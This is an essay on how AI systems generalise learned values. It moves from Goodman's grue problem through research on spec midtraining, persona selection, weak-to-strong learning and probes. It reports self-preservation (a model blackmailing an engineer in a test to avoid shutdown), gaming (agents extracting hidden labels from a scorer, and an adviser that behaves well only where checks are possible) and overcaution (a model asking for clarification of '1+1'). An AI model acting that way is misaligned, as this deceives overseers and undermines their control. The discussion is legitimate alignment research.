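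For the medical adviser, the rule excludes function G, since nobody has a record of making predictions with "grood", but gives no preference between B and A. People have long made predictions with "good for the patient", but they have also relied on "what doctors recommend", for instance when choosing a medicine. If neither phrase is clearly better entrenched, Goodman's definitions make both hypotheses nonprojectible, and the company isn't justified in expecting either continuation.

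Scientists keep inventing new words, and a rule that favoured only old ones would be useless to them, so Goodman let a new predicate inherit entrenchment from related predicates. He also described how background generalisations support new predictions. If someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each contains only one colour, a single red marble from the next bag is a good reason to expect the rest of that bag to be red. Goodman called a generalisation like "every bag in this stack is uniform in colour" an *overhypothesis*. A learner with suitable overhypotheses about values might need only a few examples to extend them correctly. But the overhypothesis "people who care about patients in easy cases also care about them in hard ones" would favour B, while "experts are usually right" would favour A.

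Goodman argued that other proposed rules also depended on entrenchment. The philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein suggested that "green" is special because a single picture can represent the colour of all green things, while no single picture can do this for all grue things. Goodman replied that this is true only for the ways of making pictures that people are used to.

Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, soon offered counterexamples to Goodman's theory as a whole and to parts it can't do without. In a later exchange, Kahane also doubted that anyone could make the required notion of conflict clear. The emerald example shows why this might be hard. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict only if some emerald is still unexamined at time t. If gemologists examined every emerald before then, both would be true. Creath, in *A Query on Entrenchment*,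 thought that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously against many attacks, but still saw an obstacle to applying it.

Entrenchment still doesn't explain why people's habits of prediction deserve trust. That matters less for values than for predictions about emeralds, because people's habits of using words help determine what they meant by their judgments. A learner that shared those habits would have a good chance of extending "better" as clinicians would, but it would not acquire them from the clinicians' labels alone.

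### What a model learns from human writing

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, may partly make up for a network's lack of evolutionary history. The network learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and it does better if it continues sentences as people would. Human writers who have just described a thousand green emeralds expect the next one to be green, and almost none of the many philosophers who have written about "grue" have used it to predict a stone's colour. A network that predicts human writers' words well therefore has to project "green" too.

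In 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed a more specific account, the *persona selection model*. In this account, a network learns during pretraining to portray the many kinds of character in human writing, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The adviser would then treat the clinicians' labels as evidence about what sort of character gives such advice, and act in new cases as that character would. This would also help explain emergent misalignment, since a character who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways.

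If the account is right, the adviser is unlikely to learn G exactly as defined, because human writing contains few characters who reverse their judgment of drug combinations whenever a reviewer can't follow them. But it contains many people who behave well only when someone can check, such as the embezzlers in novels and court records who kept perfect accounts wherever the auditor looked. Flatterers and doctors who follow custom are familiar too, and they would extend the labels more as A does. So human writing makes an arbitrary patch less likely, but it also provides examples of several bad continuations.

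Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found signs that models fall back on characters of this kind. They investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than rewards for such behaviour in later training. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the test the model acted as an agent with software tools. In their view, it therefore reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

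In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. We would expect this if safety training had improved the Claude character and left others mostly unchanged. The researchers also trained a base model, which has only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model then misbehaved significantly less often in the tests, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

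### Two values from the same cheeses

If pretraining sets the odds between natural rivals, developers might be able to shift those odds by adding to the text. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They took a *spec*, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave, and generated varied documents discussing it. The model trained on these before it saw any examples of the behaviour.

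In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used chats in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter base model, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

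The researchers then asked about subjects the cheese chats had not covered. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper, more accessible items in areas like art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

Affordability and American identity are natural rivals here because the cheese preferences fit both. The preferences could not have determined which value was learned, so the documents must have. The company with the medical adviser is looking for this kind of influence.

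The cheese chats still mattered, since models trained on the documents and general instructions without them extended the value less well. One plausible reason is that the chats gave the model evidence that the documents described its own behaviour. Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability that the documents apply to it, and that each preference in the chats has probability 0.9 if they do and 0.5 if they don't. Five such preferences multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which raises the probability that the documents apply to 95%. The same preferences would give the other copy equally strong evidence that its own documents apply to it.

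The experiment was easier than the adviser's problem because the cheese preferences fitted both values equally well, so the documents had no contrary evidence to outweigh. The company's labels may not be neutral. By the earlier calculation, just two patterned mistakes that function A predicts would outweigh documents that multiplied the odds of B over A by a thousand.

People have also talked about both values for centuries. Li and colleagues did not write a spec that explained the cheeses by a value like "affordable if a shopper could check the price, expensive if not". If a model learned that value as readily as the other two, documents could teach a model almost any extension, good or bad. If it learned the value less readily, that would be evidence that it had absorbed human habits of projection.

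### Rules with and without explanations

Li and colleagues also ran a test more closely related to safety, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The test was very different from the fine-tuning examples, which were short conversations without tools. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

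They compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant reasons in writing before it replies. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. The models also needed far fewer examples with the documents. To match its performance without them, Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many plain examples, or a tenth as many with written reasoning. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to 80,000, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up on that model, and almost no harmful actions remained with either method. The documents therefore made good behaviour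 on this test easier to reach, but may not have been necessary for it.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped or just the extra detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many more specific rules until it was as long as the spec with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour.

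Reasons worked better than extra rules against one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. Extra rules reduced the rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons reduced them to 2% and 0%. So a rule that looks clear to its author can be read another way, and an explanation can make that other reading harder to defend.

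### Teaching by example

Kutasov and colleagues studied the same question by varying the content of their training examples. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled their tests, each offering the AI an unethical way to achieve a goal. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the unethical option. The average rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%, although the correct action was the same in the examples and the tests.

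Next they added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values when it generated the examples, then removed the instructions before training on the examples. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. The actions in the two sets were equally acceptable, so the difference came from the rest of the text.

Kutasov and colleagues had also tried choosing examples with the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than selecting for the right action. They think the preference model was a poor judge of proper behaviour in this setting, where people could check the behaviour.

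The best set of examples looked much less like the tests. In those examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

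The examples differed in more than the reasons they gave, so we can't conclude that a model extends its values correctly once it has learned the reasons for them. The most important step in making the advice was a final rewrite, in which Claude compared its answer with the constitution and revised the answer. Without the rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%. The unrevised advice probably also contained reasons, so much of the difference must have come from the quality of the reasons or something else that the rewrite improved.

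The rewrite also means the reasons came from a language model's reading of the constitution. If that model had taken "good advice" to mean advice that sounds good to a reader, its revisions could have passed that meaning on.

Training on documents had a separate effect. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of documents about the constitution, emphasizing stories about AIs behaving well, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

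Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted both methods for Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document describing desirable traits and used a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to generate training data from it. Fine-tuning on chats that displayed the traits produced mild to significant improvements on all four safety tests. Midtraining on documents about the traits improved results on most of the tests. In one test, a simulated therapy client tried to get the model to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditor adapted its pressure over five turns to make the model violate a trait.

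In the team's early attempts at midtraining, models could list the traits they were supposed to have but did not reliably display them in conversation. So when a company's adviser correctly describes the values it is supposed to have, that is weak evidence that it has learned them.

Another early failure is a small example of a wrong extension. To teach what it called appropriate agency, the team wrote chats in which the model asked for clarification when a question was unclear. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" The examples were sensible, but they fitted both "ask if the question is unclear" and "always ask". The intended function had a condition, so a preference for functions without a switch would have favoured the wrong one.

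The team could correct such habits because anyone can see that 1+1 needs no clarification, but other habits were less obvious. When the team removed examples that opened with an immediate verdict on the user's claim, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 52% to 41%. Removing examples that began by validating the user's feelings reduced that habit from 26% to 20%. Neither change had much effect on how often the model endorsed delusions, so the team would not have found these habits from the safety score.

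### A negative result

Training a model on documents does not always change its behaviour far from the documents' subject. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs chose a good action, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs chose a bad one. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training.

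On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs in situations much like those in the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly further from the documents. On a varied set of chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly got similar scores, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one of these tests, which measures concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

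The researchers suggest that either kind of document may have made the whole subject of alignment more prominent to the model, making good behaviour easier to learn in later training. If so, the documents' moral content had little effect in situations very different from those they described.

OpenAI's documents were articles, lectures, stories and other texts about fictional scenarios, and they did not explain a spec. This could explain why the results differed from Li and colleagues', though perhaps not fully, because the documents did include the AI's reasons for rejecting the other action. The later training may matter as much. Li and colleagues got their large improvements by training on the documents and then on examples of the intended behaviour, and the documents alone helped much less. OpenAI's models received no such examples.

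But Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour by training on stories, followed only by general chat training, so a lack of matching examples can't be the whole explanation either. The model, the amount of reinforcement learning and the quality of the documents also differed between the studies, and nobody has varied these one at a time. OpenAI remains interested in other kinds of midtraining, including on documents about a spec. For now, a company can't assume that training a model on writing about good behaviour will make it behave well in unfamiliar cases.

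### What a value's description leaves out

Developers write specs in ordinary language, so it would help if they could tell from the wording how training on one value will affect others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured the effect on the others, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's honesty score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on kindness, the effect would be 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to the maximum score of 1.

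They then tried to predict these effects before training, using the 49 values for which they had enough data to train models by two different methods. One prediction method compared the written descriptions of two values, assuming that training on one would spread to the other if the descriptions were similar. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement in order. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it produced replies that supported a value with its activity when it produced replies that opposed it, and reached a correlation of 0.45.

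So a developer who compares the descriptions of two values may learn very little about whether training on one will strengthen the other. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a result that can't be predicted from the definition of empathy. The persona selection model may explain it, since sympathetic characters in human writing often go along with what a distressed person believes.

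The low correlation does not conflict with the cheese experiment, because Li and colleagues trained their models on the explanations, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs on behaviour that expressed each value and used the descriptions only to make predictions. For those predictions, Liu and colleagues also relied on a separate, general-purpose model of sentence similarity. The predictions improved substantially when they gave that model examples of behaviour instead of descriptions.

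Values that were close together in one model's internal arrangement were usually close together in the others', with an average rank correlation of 0.84 across eight combinations of base model and training method. We would expect this if pretraining had given all the models roughly the same human habits. However, the models came from only two families, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether people would arrange the values in the same way. As with the earlier comparison of vision and language models, such agreement doesn't rule out a rival that all the models share.

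### Rival readings of a reason

The words in a stated reason have to apply to new cases, just as the labels do. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, gave an example of why this is difficult. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. The person could explain that they meant to count two heaps together. But they have only ever counted small heaps, so "count" could also mean something that matches ordinary counting only for small heaps, and the words in any further explanation would have the same problem.

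"Recommend whatever benefits the patient most" has the same weakness. A learner could take "benefits" to mean "grenefits", which means the opposite in cases no one can check, or to mean whatever raters would describe as a benefit. The company could add a sentence to exclude these readings, but that sentence would also need interpreting. Every experiment with stated reasons is also limited because the researchers could score only cases they could judge.

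People escape this regress in practice because they learn to use words through shared training and seldom consider deviant readings. A pretrained model has learned from text written by people with that training, which is probably why the cheese documents worked. Li and colleagues did not have to define "affordable" for art or fashion, because Llama's pretraining data already included people applying the word to paintings and coats. The documents only had to indicate which familiar concept to use.

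Reasons can therefore provide evidence that labels can't about how to judge uncheckable cases. The company could write that the adviser should recommend the plan that does more good, even when reviewers would prefer a more familiar one. Clinicians can sincerely endorse that sentence without knowing which of two thirty-year plans is better. The sentence covers uncheckable cases in general terms, and B satisfies it while A does not. It is evidence for B if the learner already understands "does more good" roughly as clinicians do.

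A could survive in a modified form. Raters who endorse the sentence will approve of replies that appear to follow it, so an adviser that aims for approval could learn to recommend the familiar-looking plan and say that it does more good. Clinicians couldn't tell that this explanation was false. A model capable enough to recognise the company's documents as training material might also conclude that they describe what the company wants to see. Li and colleagues' Llama models trained on the documents before learning to act as assistants, which makes that conclusion less likely for them. A model could still reach it later if it works out where the documents came from.

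The clinicians may also be wrong about their own reasons. They might honestly say they chose a reply because it would help the patient, when its confident tone had influenced them more. If the labels followed tone but the documents described benefit to the patient, the learner would have conflicting evidence.

Pretraining helps least where human usage is divided. Writers disagree, for example, about treatments that prolong life but change the patient's personality, and a model that learned perfectly from all their writing would learn the disagreement too. The company could add documents about such treatments, but it would first have to decide what to write in them.

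## Tests that tell rival value functions apart

Developers can test which function a learner has learned instead of relying only on its biases. A useful test question is one that people can answer and for which rival functions give different outputs. In the cheese experiment, for example, questions about art and transport separated a taste for affordable things from a taste for American ones. Functions B, A and G agree on every checkable case by definition, so no such question can separate them. But a real system may learn a function that differs from B in cases that people could easily check but nobody thought to include.

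### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

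Anyone can see whether the agent got the coin, so the researchers could correct the mistake. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. But in a maze game where the target was cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the cheese's usual position until the researchers let the cheese appear in quite a large area. The amount of variation needed seems to depend on the task.

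These remedies work only if someone suspects the right rival. Even in CoinRun, the agent might have learned either to go right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

### Training candidates to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a way to find rivals without guessing them in advance. Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier could look at the animal and another at the background, and both would be perfectly accurate. Their method has two stages:

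1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled photographs, but the heads must also make different predictions on a second, unlabelled set that includes cows on sand.
2. Find the unlabelled photographs that divide the heads most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that does best.

In the first stage, the training loss includes the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how well one head's predictions can be inferred from the other's. Two heads that always gave opposite answers would disagree as much as possible, but they could rely on the same feature. Their mutual information would be high, so the method discourages such pairs. This makes it better suited to finding natural rivals like A than patched ones like G.

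The researchers tested the method on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, worse than guessing, while the new method scored 82.4%. The new method normally used 16 extra labels, though in some experiments one was enough. It was less reliable on a standard set of celebrity photographs, where its accuracy on the worst group was only 55%.

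The method could help a medical company. Lee and colleagues mention a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. A few X-rays from untreated patients would expose that error, because doctors can diagnose those patients too.

Stuart Armstrong has applied a similar idea to agents. His *Concept Extrapolation* uses that name for the skill of safely extending a concept or goal from the narrow training situation in which it was defined to a more general one. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels without any reward, with the coin in random places. Their proprietary algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.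 A person could then look at a picture of a high-scoring situation under each candidate and supply the one bit of information needed to choose between them.

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple script that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Agent maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent maximising the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

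The last agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which suggests that it was pursuing coins. But it missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the researchers tried only one game.

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, now proposes a larger research programme. A system would learn to notice when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values, work out which features should determine its decision, and reach a decision it can improve with outside feedback. Armstrong argues that this is harder than revising scientific concepts. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful, but an AI whose goal is to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering when its picture of the world changes. The programme is still a plan, and Armstrong accepts that researchers will have to attempt it to find out whether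 its three parts belong together.

### From easy cases to hard ones

In another kind of test, researchers train a model only on easy cases, then measure how well it does on harder ones that experts can still judge. If it did well, that would be some reason to expect good results on cases slightly beyond what experts can judge.

The evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training on the easiest questions in one broad knowledge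 benchmark helped with slightly harder ones, but the benefit faded quickly and was mostly gone in the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

Earlier studies had more encouraging results. Kordi and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They suspect that such studies overestimated the effect by using human ratings of difficulty, which hardly match what is difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. This should worry the company with the medical adviser, because a case that seems to a clinician only slightly harder than the training cases could be very different for the model.

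The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on worked answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on 802 easier problems improved on harder ones with every method tested except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the models gained almost nothing or got worse, unless the researchers trained them in two stages designed to help them transfer it. Emergent misalignment also weakened when researchers changed the format of the training data, so both good and bad lessons can depend on format.

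These experiments mostly measure whether a model can find the right answer, but the company also needs to know what its adviser is trying to achieve. An adviser could fail on a hard case because it doesn't understand the disease, or succeed because it predicted what an expert would say.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong experiments come closer to the problem of learning from fallible raters. A small model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The small model stands in for people and the larger one for an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers score the result by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

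PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The PGR would be 0 for a student that learned to reproduce its teacher's judgments, as function A reproduces those of raters, and close to 1 for a student that learned what the teacher was trying to judge.

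OpenAI researchers introduced the approach in 2023 and found that students often do better than their teachers, but not as well as they would if trained on correct labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops one explanation, that the teacher's labels draw out knowledge the student already has from pretraining.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 after another five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics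 but made results on code worse. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' leading methods gained half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR computed from correct labels, which the company would not have. Some agents worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified results obtained by cheating, but honest agents also used the score to decide which ideas to keep, and nobody could compute such a score for thirty-year treatment plans. In the chat experiment, the "correct" labels were preferences between replies, so a perfect score could not show that a student had learned benefit rather than approval.

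Using a small model in place of human teachers may also make the test too easy. Pretraining trains a large model extensively to predict human opinions, including mistaken ones, but hardly at all to predict the errors of a particular small model. The large model may therefore learn to imitate a human teacher much more easily than a small-model one.

### Looking inside the model

Two functions that give the same verdicts may compute them differently, so researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Lee and colleagues did a simple version of this with images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, one digit always appeared with cars and another with trucks. Two heads gave the same answer for an image, but maps of the image regions that influenced each head showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew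 that the label was meant to describe the vehicle could pick the right head from one training image, without any new label.

If this worked for the medical adviser, it could tell B from A without anyone having to judge an uncheckable case. The company would look for internal features that track the patient's future health and others that track reviewers' reactions, change each in turn, and see which affected the adviser's recommendation. These features don't occupy separate parts of an image, as a digit and a vehicle do, so the company would first have to identify them.

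Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, identified a related feature in weak-to-strong experiments, which train a strong student model on a weak teacher's answers. They trained a *probe*, a small network that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the teacher's answer was correct. After training it on questions with known answers, they applied it to other sets of questions and gave the student only the answers it rated most likely to be correct. In one experiment, the teacher was right 43.1% of the time and the student 73.8% before training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy to 74.7%, while training on those chosen with the probe raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels.

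The probe also worked on mathematics problems harder than the ones the researchers trained it on, but it became less reliable when they changed the kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Because it had learned from checkable answers, it had the same problem as the adviser. A probe for "this answer is correct" and one for "an expert would accept this answer" could give the same readings on every training question.

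Some probes don't need labels. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents discovered, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for an internal signal that reversed when the two replies swapped places. If the signal indicates a 70% chance that the first reply is better, it should indicate 30% after the swap. Predictions of approval and predictions of benefit meet this condition equally well, so it can't tell them apart. The condition also doesn't determine which end of the signal means "better", so the method used the weak teacher's labels to decide.

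A network may also contain more than one goal-like function. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies. Finding a feature that represents benefit in the adviser would therefore not show that the feature controls its advice. Changing the feature and seeing whether the recommendation changes would be better evidence, at least for the cases the company tested.

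### Testing the medical adviser

The company could run such tests on 200 old cases in which ordinary reviewers compared two treatments after ten minutes with a summary of the patient's notes. A specialist panel later spent a month on each case with the full records and laboratory results. It confirmed 160 of the reviewers' verdicts and overturned 40. We assume that the panel was right and that the adviser can work out from the full records which treatment was better.

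| Function the adviser might have learned | 160 confirmed cases | 40 overturned cases | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (B) | Right | Right | Odd-looking plan |
| Approval of ordinary reviewers | Right | Wrong | Familiar plan |
| Benefit, reversed where ordinary reviewers can't check | Right | Wrong | Familiar plan |
| Approval of the panel | Right | Right | Familiar plan |
| Benefit, reversed where the panel can't check | Right | Right | Familiar plan |

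The 40 overturned cases are very informative. Suppose that, in these cases, benefit gives a wrong verdict by accident 1% of the time and ordinary reviewers' approval gives a correct one by accident 1% of the time. Correct answers in all 40 would then favour benefit over approval by about 265 bits, more than three times the 81 bits by which ten patterned mistakes favoured A in the earlier calculation. The company could also add the panel's verdicts to the training data, where they would count strongly against the second and third functions.

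The last two functions pass every test that B passes. They are the same kinds of rival as before, except that the panel replaces the ordinary reviewers. If the company hired a better panel, it could build the same table again with that panel in the last two rows, and it could repeat this after any number of tests.

All the experiments above have this limit. Researchers could score them because someone could see the coin, recognise the bird or look up the answer to the mathematics problem. Withholding the answer to a hard question doesn't make the question uncheckable, so a system that followed G exactly would still answer it correctly.

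However, a real system can act on checkability only as well as it can detect it. The company could therefore disguise checkable cases as uncheckable ones, for instance by removing any sign that a trial had already settled the question, and see whether the adviser reversed its advice. This test would become harder to run as the adviser got better at recognising tests. It also would not expose an adviser that followed the panel's approval, because such an adviser does not need to know whether a case is checkable.

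### When the boundary keeps moving

The best reply to this limit uses an overhypothesis. Goodman's example is that every bag of marbles in a stack is uniform in colour. For values, each bag would correspond to a set of cases that people become able to check at about the same time, and the overhypothesis would be that advisers trained by a particular method turn out to be right whenever a new set of cases becomes checkable. If that has happened repeatedly, the company has some reason to trust the method on cases that nobody can check yet.

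One such occasion arose in medicine in the 1980s, when many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. In a 1989 trial, patients taking flecainide or a similar drug were more than twice as likely to die as patients taking a placebo. Suppose a method trained an adviser using only clinicians' verdicts from before the trial and patient records from which a careful reader could infer the danger. If the adviser recommended against the drugs, that would count against the hypothesis that the method teaches advisers to follow current medical opinion. The company would need to keep later writing out of the adviser's pretraining, because the adviser could otherwise have learned about the trial from it.

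Suppose the method passes ten such tests. If the company initially treats every success rate as equally likely, and treats the tests as repeated draws from one source, then by Laplace's rule of succession the method has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of passing the next test. Its chance of passing the next ten in a row is only 11/21, or about 52%. So even ten passes out of ten would leave a lot of doubt about cases many steps beyond the present boundary.

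The tests are probably not like repeated draws, because the cases that became checkable were the easier ones to check. The company could also fool itself by trying too many methods. If 1,000 methods each had a 50% chance of passing any given test by luck, about one would pass all ten. To avoid this, the company would have to choose its method first and then wait for new cases. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tried their agents' methods on new subjects.

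A sceptic can also change the overhypothesis itself to "this method is right at every boundary people will reach, and wrong beyond the last one", which fits the ten successes equally well. So the inference from a good record is inductive and, like every prediction about emeralds, depends on preferring some regularities over others. It can't give certainty, but the record is still useful because the tests rule out many real ways for a method to fail, including some that would have affected patients long before the last boundary. The record helps least with cases that will never become checkable, where even a natural rival such as "what the best available experts would eventually approve of" could keep a perfect record and still be wrong.

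### Acting when the candidates disagree

A system that keeps several candidate functions can at least detect when they disagree. If a clinician can judge the case, the adviser could then ask one and use the answer to eliminate candidates. For the patient with the rare disease, nobody can supply the answer, and waiting may do harm. Deferring to the patient would respect their right to choose but would not make either plan easier to evaluate.

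Sometimes another option scores acceptably under every candidate value function. Suppose the two thirty-year plans could share a first year of treatment, after which doctors could still choose either plan. The benefit and approval scores below run from 0 to 10, and 6 is the lowest acceptable score.

| Option | Benefit | Panel's approval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking plan | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
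| Familiar plan | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Shared first year, then decide | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only the third option is acceptable under both functions, and it also has the highest average. But which option has the highest average can change with the scale of each candidate's scores. If the approval scores ran from 0 to 100 instead, the familiar plan would have the highest average. Maximising an average also works best when the candidates' goals are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues' agent could collect the coin and then continue to the right-hand end, but a patient can't follow two conflicting plans for thirty years.

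Whether any option is acceptable under all the candidate functions depends on which functions the company includes. If it added function G, which reverses the benefit scores in this case, the three options would score −9, −4 and −7, and none would be acceptable under G. Any option that scored above 0 under B would score below 0 under G, so it could never be acceptable under both. To use this approach, the company would have to exclude G. No verified judgment counts against G, so the company would need another reason, such as G's extra complexity.

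## Whether there is one intended extension

So far, the medical adviser example has stipulated which thirty-year plan does more good, which assumes that there is a right answer even though people can't find it. This is reasonable for some uncheckable cases. For example, whether one plan would leave a patient in less pain than another depends on the patient's body, even if nobody can find out. It is less clear that there is a right answer about whether to give a patient a drug that would end their depression but also change their personality. Clinicians' past labels may never have settled what "better" means for such a patient, and philosophers disagree about what else could settle it.

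### What makes "plus" mean addition

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke raised this kind of doubt about "plus", a word whose meaning seems clear. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant addition by "plus" rather than quaddition, which gives the same answers for numbers below 57 but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. If they meant quaddition, they should now answer 5 to 68 + 57.

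Kripke's sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, and that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He disputes whether "plus" stood for addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic will accept any fact, mental or physical, as an answer. But the fact must make it true that the person meant addition and show why they ought to say "125" now.

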